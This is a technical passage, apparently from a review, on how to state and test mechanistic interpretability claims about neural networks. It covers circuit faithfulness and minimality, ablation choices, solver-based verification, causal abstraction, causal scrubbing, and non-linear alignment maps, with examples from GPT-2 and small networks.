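- **Gap between averages:** the mean of M(C, x) and the mean of M(N, x) differ by at most t.

Each version implies the next, but not the reverse. If a circuit's score is 3 too high on half the inputs and 3 too low on the other half, the gap between averages is 0, while the average gap and the largest gap are both 3.

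### What the best-known circuit paper fixed

Wang and colleagues fixed most of these symbols for the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" in GPT-2 small:

| Symbol | Their choice |
|---|---|
| D | Sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects |
| C | 26 attention heads, each at particular token positions, plus all MLP layers |
| A | Replace a head's output with its mean over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names |
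| M | The logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name |
| Type of gap | Gap between averages |
| t | None |

The MLP layers belong to C because Wang and colleagues never ablated them when testing the circuit. In a separate experiment, the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first. "26 heads account for this behaviour" is therefore short for "26 heads and all the MLP layers".

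The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the effect. We can't judge the claim without specifying t, the largest difference allowed, because the claim is true for t = 0.5 and false for t = 0.4.

The choice of metric also matters. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task is 79.7%, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. They counted a success whenever the model ranked the right name above the other name. A model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a word like "the" first. This probably explains much of the difference, though the prompts may differ too.

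### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a good circuit. Let F(C) be the mean of M(C, x) over D, and let C∖K be the circuit with the components in K ablated as well.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(N) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of C, |F(N∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the other components such that removing v from C∖K changes F a lot.

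Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out backup routes. Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only the first route is faithful. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the answer, so the circuit is incomplete. Minimality needs a K for a similar reason, since neither route seems to matter until the other is removed.

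The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search that removed heads one at a time to widen the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Completeness requires a small gap for every subset, so the circuit fails the criterion for any reasonable tolerance. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the main circuit, so the simpler circuit would rank higher if faithfulness were the only criterion.

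These definitions are exact except for "small" and "a lot", but they don't quite match their names. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a network that adds the outputs of three components: A, which does the whole task, and two others that always output +1 and −1. If we zero only one of the constants, the sum is wrong. The full set {A, +1, −1} therefore counts as faithful, complete and minimal, but so does {A}. The circuit {A, +1} counts as incomplete, and removing +1 makes it complete. If we describe the two constants as a single component, the full set stops being minimal, although the network's computation is unchanged. This is a misformalization, and the claim also needs to specify what counts as one component.

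In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan separate four meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Two components output x₁, one outputs x₂, two output 1 when the inputs differ, and one always outputs 0. The whole network computes x₂, because each pair of identical components cancels out and the constant 0 has no effect.

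| Kind of minimal circuit | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | The x₂ component and both x₁ components |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | One x₁ component and one "inputs differ" component |
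| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | The x₂ component alone |

Wang and colleagues' criterion doesn't match any of the four, because it tests each component after removing others.

### How the ablation method changes the circuit

Consider a model that outputs a + b, where a and b come from two components. On the test inputs, a is always 5, while b is 1 or 9 equally often. Let the tolerance be 1 on every input. The errors from ablating one component are:

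| Component ablated | Set to zero | Set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 |
| b | 1 or 9 | 4 |

For the same model and inputs, the minimal circuit is {a, b} if ablating a component means setting it to zero, but only {b} if it means replacing it with its average, because a is then dispensable.

Whether a circuit counts as faithful also depends on which type of gap is measured. Setting b to its mean of 5 leaves the average output at 10, so the gap between averages is zero. By that measure, even the circuit with no components is faithful.

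The two ablation methods test different things, so neither is wrong. Setting *a* to zero tests whether the output needs *a*, while setting it to its mean tests whether *a* helps the output vary between inputs. A third method, resampling, replaces *a* with its value on another input. By this test, *a* is dispensable if the other input comes from the same test set, but may be essential if it comes from ordinary text in which *a* varies.

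*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a real example from a tiny compiled transformer that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of the model's connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Conmy and colleagues had included this connection in the correct circuit, which is right under zero ablation. But they tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resampling, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

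### How far the scores move

Miller and colleagues list six choices involved in any ablation experiment, including which value to substitute, whether to ablate whole components or connections, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

They then varied the choices for the indirect object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well over 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling generally gave lower scores than using means, and ablating every token position also generally lowered the score. The score was higher for sentences that name the repeated person first, and it rose with the number of sentences used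 to compute the means.

The order of averaging and dividing also changed the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which produced lower scores than averaging the percentages.

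The scores of single prompts also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably exaggerate the problem, because a percentage becomes huge whenever the full model gives the two names nearly equal probabilities. But the spread in the middle half suggests that the 87% partly reflects high and low scores cancelling out.

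### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each get the better score on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- **Independence:** once one removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
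- **Minimality:** removing any of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing irrelevant ones. For comparison, the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes connections from those.

They applied these tests to two circuits compiled by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
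| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (predicting a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The greater-than and indirect object circuits come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit without making either less faithful.

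Despite these failures, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even random ones with 90% as many connections as the full model. The equivalence test is an odd measure of faithfulness, because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the inputs and 3 below it on the rest passes.

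Passing a test is also weak evidence. A pass on the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss one.

Later work responded to these problems by stating more in the claim itself. Hadad and colleagues prove circuits faithful over a whole range of ablation values instead of picking one value, and they cite Miller and colleagues' paper among their reasons.

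### What a thousand prompts can show

Suppose a circuit gives the wrong answer on a share p of the inputs in D. The chance that n independent prompts include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this chance is 5% if p is about 0.3%. Testing 1,000 prompts and finding no failures therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

If D contains 59 million template sentences, the circuit could still fail on almost 180,000 of them. The run also gives no information about the worst case. The circuit could be slightly or completely wrong on those sentences, and they could all involve one unusual name.

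The calculation also requires fresh prompts, because a circuit's success on the prompts used to choose it proves little. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani chose circuits in a GPT-2-sized model on one set of prompts and tested them on another. When the task was to close a bracket with the right type, the first circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to choose it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second, chosen with 512 prompts, was right on 255 of 256 new ones. A third, chosen with 768, was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. For closing quotation marks, two circuits passed tests of 256 new prompts before a third, with 17 connections, missed one of 512.

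### How a solver certifies a circuit

A small example shows how a verifier can find errors that sampling misses. Take a model that computes

f(x) = x + ReLU(10x − 9)

for x between 0 and 1, and a circuit that keeps only the first term. If we test the circuit at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, it matches the model perfectly. A verifier instead works out that 10x − 9 lies between −9 and 1, so the missing term lies between 0 and 1. This proves that the circuit is within 1 of the model everywhere. If we ask for a tolerance of 0.5, the verifier can return x = 1 as a counterexample.

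For real networks, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and have a verifier bound the difference between their outputs. They define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ:

- **Input robustness:** the ablated components have fixed values, and the circuit stays within δ of the model for every input in a small region around each of the chosen images.
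- **Patching robustness:** the images are fixed, and the circuit stays within δ for all values that the ablated components could take on inputs in a region.

They tested both on small image classifiers from the verification literature. The circuit components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns, for CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images from a taxiing aircraft). The table compares certified circuits with ones found by the usual method of testing sampled inputs or setting the ablated parts to zero. Sizes and times are averages.

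| Dataset | Guarantee | Size, usual method | Size, certified | Usual circuits that met the guarantee | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Input | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | Input | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | Input | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | Input | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |
| MNIST | Patching | 20.0 | 17.0 | 58% | 12 minutes |
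| CIFAR-10 | Patching | 65.1 | 65.6 | 46% | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | Patching | 32.6 | 34.3 | 38% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | Patching | 5.8 | 5.4 | 57% | 3 minutes |

The usual method took less than a second per circuit. Setting ablated parts to their means instead of zero gave similar results, with 33% to 63% of circuits meeting the patching guarantee. The certified circuits are about the same size as the others, so certification mainly adds computing time. But each certificate covers only small regions around the images used to find the circuit, so it doesn't extend to a new image of the same digit.

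Hadad and colleagues also prove that a simple search yields a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search goes through the components once and removes each one it can without losing faithfulness.

That condition can fail. In a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, the x term alone is faithful, but adding either ReLU term makes the circuit unfaithful. The search keeps all three terms because removing any one causes an error, even though removing both ReLU terms together would not.

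Requiring both robustness guarantees at once avoids this problem if two conditions hold. The patching region must include the input region, and any values that two sets of components can take separately within the patching region must also be possible together. The second condition is a strong assumption, since components that read the same input rarely vary independently. A citation of the minimality guarantee that omits this assumption is incomplete.

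To find the smallest faithful circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for "blocking sets", groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The blocking sets found so far give a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs, the simple search found a circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller circuit is faithful.

### Transformers rebuilt so that a solver can check them

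Somani applied solvers to language tasks. He first trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters to close quotation marks and brackets, with 128 possible inputs for each task. The solver verified four properties of a three-connection circuit for quotes and a six-connection circuit for brackets:

- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every input.
- Changing irrelevant parts of the input doesn't change the choice.
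- Setting any one of its connections to zero changes the choice on at least one input.
- No small change to the final activations changes the choice.

Somani notes that one can check the first property by running all 128 inputs. The solver is most useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many perturbations.

He also checked two short programs, one for brackets and one for quotes, that were supposed to describe circuits from earlier work. He trained a small network to imitate each circuit so that the solver could compare the program with the imitation. Both programs had matched all the examples used to construct them. The solver proved the bracket program correct for every input in a bounded set, but it refuted the quote program with the three-symbol input `!"!`, for which the program gave a double quote and the circuit a single one.

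This direct approach failed at the scale of GPT-2 small. Attention multiplies one set of unknown quantities by another, and the resulting formulas were too hard for the solver when the vectors had 768 numbers. Somani therefore trained a version of the model with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalization steps, and replaced two attention heads with short programs that determine where to attend. He then adjusted those heads' outputs and left all other weights unchanged.

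The resulting circuit for closing quotes has three connections and runs from the word embeddings through the first MLP layer and one program head to the output. It passed all four checks on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. The robustness check had become simple arithmetic. If each coordinate of the final activations can move by up to ε, the right quote's lead over the wrong one shrinks by at most

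ε × Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

where u and v are the vectors that turn the activations into the two logits. The choice can't change if the lead is larger than this. It was larger on every prompt for ε = 0.01, and would have been for any ε below about 0.015.

Somani says that he verified a rebuilt model, not GPT-2, and reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the 1,280 prompts. Without its program head, the circuit was right on only 640 of the prompts, no better than guessing, but the full model was still right on 1,256 after he removed both program heads. The proof shows that the circuit is enough to make the right choice, but the model has another way to make it, so the circuit would probably be incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition.

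### Why small circuits are hard to find

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can check it. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and its neurons have far more.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that no search method can avoid this problem in general, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. They study the task of finding a circuit in a multi-layer perceptron that has at most u neurons and gives the same output as the network.

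For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but no fast method can find one in every network unless P = NP. For all inputs at once, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class most theorists believe is harder still. The order of the quantifiers matters again here, because one circuit has to work for every input, so even checking a candidate is hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists several such "for every input" properties of networks as co-NP-complete, which helps explain why verifiers become slow.

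The search is still hard in shallow networks. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't make it easy either, because Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of approximation. But finding a quasi-minimal circuit remains easy, at least for a single input. If we number the components from 1 to n and remove them in order, the circuit works when none are gone and fails when all are, so at some point removing one more component breaks it. A binary search finds such a point in about log₂ n tests, or 8 for 144 heads. The search that goes through the components once needs 144 tests, and repeating it until every remaining head is essential can take 10,440.

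Adolfi and colleagues argue that common circuit-finding algorithms succeed partly because they solve this easier problem. That would explain why published circuits often contain removable parts, as Shi and colleagues found.

These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes small circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. They also show that one can translate the single-input problem into a logical satisfiability problem, which existing solvers often handle well even though it is hard in the worst case.

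### Isn't the claim only about averages?

Researchers could object that they mean a circuit accounts for a behaviour on average, not for every input, so a single strange sentence doesn't refute their claim.

An average-case claim is legitimate, and often more useful than a worst-case claim for understanding how a model usually works. It can also be just as exact. If D is finite, one can compute the average by running the model on every input, and some researchers have proved bounds on a small model's average accuracy from an explanation of its mechanism.

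But an average depends on the distribution it is taken over. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appear twice. GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of sentences where it preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The claim "on average, the model names the right person" holds for both sets of sentences, but the model's preference is much weaker in the second, and a circuit tested on the first set may not explain the second.

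The distribution includes the proportions of different kinds of input. If a circuit keeps 95% of the effect on one word order and 75% on another, its average could be anywhere in between, depending on how many sentences of each kind the researcher generates. The researcher also has to specify whether the gap between the circuit and the full model is measured on each input and then averaged, or measured between their average outputs.

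### Likely outcomes

These verdicts are inference from the tests and theorems above.

Formalizing the claim "this circuit accounts for the behaviour" would usually turn it into a numerical bound. For the indirect object circuit, the bound would be something like "on these templates, with these mean ablations, 26 heads and all the MLP layers keep at least 85% of the average logit difference". That is probably true, and a computer could check whether it is by running the model on every sentence.

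The worst-case version of the claim, with a tight tolerance, is probably false for most circuits found in language models by testing samples. The variation between prompts in Miller and colleagues' results suggests this, as do Somani's circuits that failed on one or two new prompts in several hundred. The claim can be true for small networks and for models rebuilt to make it provable.

The indirect object circuit is not complete by the definition in the paper that proposed it, unless one accepts a tolerance of about 3 on a scale where the full model scores 3.56. The claim that a circuit is minimal has no fixed truth value until someone chooses an ablation method, a unit of description and one of the competing definitions of "minimal". Under the strictest definition, no one can currently prove that a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 is minimal.

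## Claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm

An algorithm claim goes beyond a circuit claim by giving the steps of the computation. Different algorithms can produce the same output for every input, so researchers test such a claim by changing an intermediate value and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly what such a test has to establish.

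### Causal abstraction, step by step

Their example is a task with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares each pair and then compares the results:

Y₁ = (x₁ equals x₂),  Y₂ = (x₃ equals x₄),  Z = (Y₁ equals Y₂)

Testing whether a network carries out this algorithm starts with listing the algorithm's variables, each with its possible values and the rule that determines it. The algorithm has four inputs, two intermediate variables and one output.

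The second step is to define an alignment map, which assigns each variable its own group of neurons and specifies which of the group's activations count as each value. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for this task. Four neurons in its first hidden layer stand for Y₁ and the other four for Y₂. The map includes no neurons from the next layer.

The third step is to swap values between two inputs. In the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), Y₁ is True and Y₂ is False, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), Y₂ is True. If we put the source's Y₂ into the base computation, both intermediate values are True and the algorithm's answer becomes True. To do the same in the network, we run it on the source, record the values of the four neurons for Y₂, then run it on the base with those neurons fixed at those values. The network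 passes this test if it now answers True.

The last step is to compute the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy.

With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 possible swaps for each intermediate variable alone and 531,441 for both at once from separate source inputs. Geiger and colleagues' code confirms that the handmade network agrees with the algorithm on all of these swaps, so in this case the claim is true as stated.

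Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. Their definition requires a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic such as the mean, and a cutoff. The claim "this network roughly implements A" is neither true nor false until someone specifies all four. An earlier definition by other researchers uses the largest distance instead of the mean. Circuit claims require the same choice between worst case and average.

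Trained networks also don't usually keep a variable in its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method Geiger and others introduced in 2023, therefore first uses a reversible function φ to turn the activations h into new coordinates φ(h). The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and applies φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. An optimizer adjusts φ, usually an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The method found a good match in a network trained on the shape task, although nothing in its weights was recognizable. But researchers using this method choose the map to make their hypothesis fit.

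### Causal scrubbing and induction heads

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was an earlier attempt to make "explanation" exact. In it, a hypothesis consists of a small diagram of a computation and a correspondence between the diagram's nodes and parts of the network. The hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a component only checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3, its activation on (8, 0, 4) should work just as well when the network runs on (5, 6, 7).

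The algorithm makes every replacement of this kind at once, working back from the output. If the hypothesis assigns a meaning to a component, the replacement comes from a random input with the same value for that meaning, but if it treats the component as unimportant, any input can be used. The network should perform about as well as before if the hypothesis is right. In causal abstraction, by contrast, many swaps should change the output, and the test is whether it changes as predicted.

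Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Their basic claim was that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They scored more detailed versions of this claim on a scale where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are randomly shuffled. The score was 88% when they added details about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they instead added details about the third head, and 72% when they added both.

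The team's other test concerned induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before. After "Mr. Dursley … Mrs. Durs", it predicts "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the earlier token marked "urs", which is "ley", and copies it.

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, translates this account into claims about the head's three inputs. The query (what the head looks for) and the value (what it copies) should depend only on the token at that position. The key (what the query is compared with) should depend only on the previous token, by way of the first-layer head. Tested separately, the claims about the query, key and value recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the induction heads' contribution to the loss. Together they recovered only 35%, so the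 team revised the hypothesis four times:

| Hypothesis | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Also includes the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads also feed into queries and keys without any restriction | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but three heads that look for copies of the current token count as always attending to that token | 86% |

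The team preferred the last version to the one that scored 91% because it makes more specific claims about what the first layer does. The score alone can't rank hypotheses, because a hypothesis that treats the whole network as important and allows no replacements would score 100% without explaining anything.

The method can also accept false hypotheses. It uses only information about which inputs count as equivalent, so it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that work against the behaviour.

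A few months later, one author said of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A low score could mean that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right with small omissions. In another comment, Buck Shlegeris credited the negative results with persuading the team to stop working on interpretability. Formalization had shown that the standard account of induction was incomplete for this model, but without a threshold it couldn't show whether any of the revised accounts was good enough.

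### Two algorithms for XOR

The phrase "the algorithm" implies that there is only one. The logical function XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, shows why this can fail. We can compute it in at least two ways:

- P and Q, where P = (A or B) and Q = not (A and B)
- S or T, where S = (A and not B) and T = (B and not A)

Now consider a network whose first layer computes P, Q and a copy of A, written as 0 for false and 1 for true. Its second layer computes

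S = ReLU(P + Q + A − 2),  T = ReLU(P + Q − A − 1)

and the network answers "true" if S + T is at least 1. If we swap P or Q with its value on another input, the answer changes exactly as the first algorithm predicts. If we swap S or T, it changes exactly as the second predicts. Both algorithms have perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

The network here carries out a longer algorithm that contains both, which we know because we designed it. But a researcher who tested only one of the two algorithms would get a perfect score and have no sign that the other existed.

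Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often this happens in trained networks. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively, starting with one that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. In this network, they found 85 circuits that still give the right answers when the rest of the network is deleted. They found an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

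They also started with an algorithm and looked for where the network might implement it. They tested only two of the at least 56 limited-depth formulas that compute XOR, yet found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

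These figures partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues count explanations. They count the same formula in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations, although a researcher who only wants to know the formula might count one. Their circuit test also covers only the circuit's outputs, so circuits that omit backup routes can pass. They suggest a stricter test that would have to account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. They don't expect simplicity to solve the problem, because choosing the smallest explanation could mean rejecting a very different one over a single extra node.

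Large language models might not behave like these networks. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. They also consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation helps people predict or control the network. On that view, researchers should claim "an algorithm" instead of "the algorithm". To formalize a claim about "the algorithm", researchers would have to prove that it fits the network and that no other algorithm does, but the papers usually offer evidence only that it fits.

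### If any alignment map is allowed

The alignment map creates a more serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a network matches every algorithm that meets these conditions:

- **Countable inputs.** One can list all possible inputs, as with finite strings of text.
- **No lost information.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
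- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- **Same task.** The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running the network on real inputs, which is how researchers usually test algorithm claims.

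XOR shows how a map can force a match. Suppose the four inputs produce four different activations in some layer, and φ relabels each activation with its P, its Q and a tag for the input it came from. If we swap P from the input (1, 1) into the base (0, 0), the result has P = 1, Q = 1 and the tag (0, 0). No input produces this combination, so we can let φ⁻¹ send it to any activation for which the network answers "true". If we send every new combination to an activation that gives the algorithm's answer, and there are enough activations to keep φ reversible, the accuracy is 100% whatever the layer computes, because we have built the algorithm into the map.

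Sutter and colleagues summarize their theorem as "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm" under reasonable assumptions. The fifth condition narrows this considerably by requiring the algorithm to give the same answers as the network. The other conditions are plausible but not guaranteed. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely lose no information, but the proof assumes weights and activations with unlimited precision. They also note that some language models might be unable to produce certain outputs, which would violate the third condition.

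The experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. They used small reversible networks as non-linear maps. On a version of the shape task with vectors instead of shapes, such a map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. In the trained network, linear maps did worse in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. This pattern disappeared with non-linear maps, which were almost perfectly accurate in every layer.

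They then tested the task that Wang and colleagues' circuit performs, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the two names. The non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it nearly perfectly throughout training.

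Two other results show limits on what such maps can do in practice. For one shape-task algorithm, which starts by copying the first input, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small. In the language task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, apparently because the map had memorized facts about particular names. The theorem guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

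### Restricting the map

Researchers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by allowing only simple maps, such as orthogonal matrices. The same experiments give this restriction some support. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, so that accuracy distinguished the trained model from the untrained one.

But the restriction then becomes part of the claim. "This network carries out algorithm A" turns into something like:

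For some orthogonal matrix at layer L, the network and A agree on at least 95% of swaps between inputs from D.

Anyone who makes this claim has to defend the choice of linear maps. If the network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map could miss an algorithm that the network carries out. Geiger and colleagues mention "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as an example, and deliberately leave linearity out of their definitions. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They are inclined to read the Pythia result as support for linear representations, but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can contribute part of the answer.

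Linear maps leave a lot of freedom too. An orthogonal matrix for 768-number vectors has 294,528 adjustable values, although a variable that occupies a single direction depends on only 767 of them. Two other conditions seem at least as useful as linearity: the map should work on inputs unlike those used to find it, and it should score much lower on an untrained copy of the network. Either condition would have ruled out the non-linear maps for the name task.

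### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A linear map can mislead even when it consists of a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied what happens when researchers patch one direction v, meaning that they replace the activation's component along v with its value on another input. If h_A and h_B are the activations on inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

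h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the rest of the network reads only the second. The first is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, so it records the difference between them but has no effect. The second is 0 on both. It could change the output but normally never does. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output changes as if the network had received input A. This happens because v combines a disconnected direction, which varies but has no effect, with a dormant one, which has an effect but doesn't vary. The result wrongly suggests that v carries the difference between A and B to the output. If we replace the whole activation (−1, 0) with (1, 0), the output doesn't change, because the network reads only the second number, which is still 0.

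Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names in Wang and colleagues' task, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They argue that MLP layers are prone to the problem because many directions in their hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output. They found a similar effect in fact editing, where an edit to the weights can succeed even if the model doesn't store the fact in those weights.

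They don't conclude that patching directions is useless. In the same task, they found a direction for name position that also passed tests of how the model uses it. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (January 2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They say the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their maps, but credit Makelov and colleagues' examples with advancing the field.

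The small example shows why the two sides can interpret the same results differently. Let w = (1, −1)/√2. The second number, which the network reads, equals (v·h − w·h)/√2. We can say that v and w both carry information about the input and normally cancel, and that patching v alone stops them from canceling. Makelov and colleagues recognize this as an equivalent description, but think it implausible that so many MLP layers really contain pairs of directions that cancel like this.

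A formal statement would have to separate two claims. The first, that patching v changes the output as switching inputs would, is true in the example. The second, that the network's output depends on the input through v in normal runs, is false on a natural reading, because the output doesn't depend on this difference. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply is that explanations from distributed alignment search still help people predict and manipulate a model. This argument defends the first claim, but the illusion is a problem for the second.

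### Asking authors to state their assumptions

These results show that an algorithm claim must assume a restricted family of maps, no dormant pathways, and perhaps uniqueness. Lin and Liu audited 30 papers, found no section on such assumptions in any of them, and argue that authors should be required to state them. They object that papers offer a high score as support for a causal claim without giving the conditions under which the score would support it. For example, a high interchange intervention accuracy may reflect a spurious alignment that the optimizer found.

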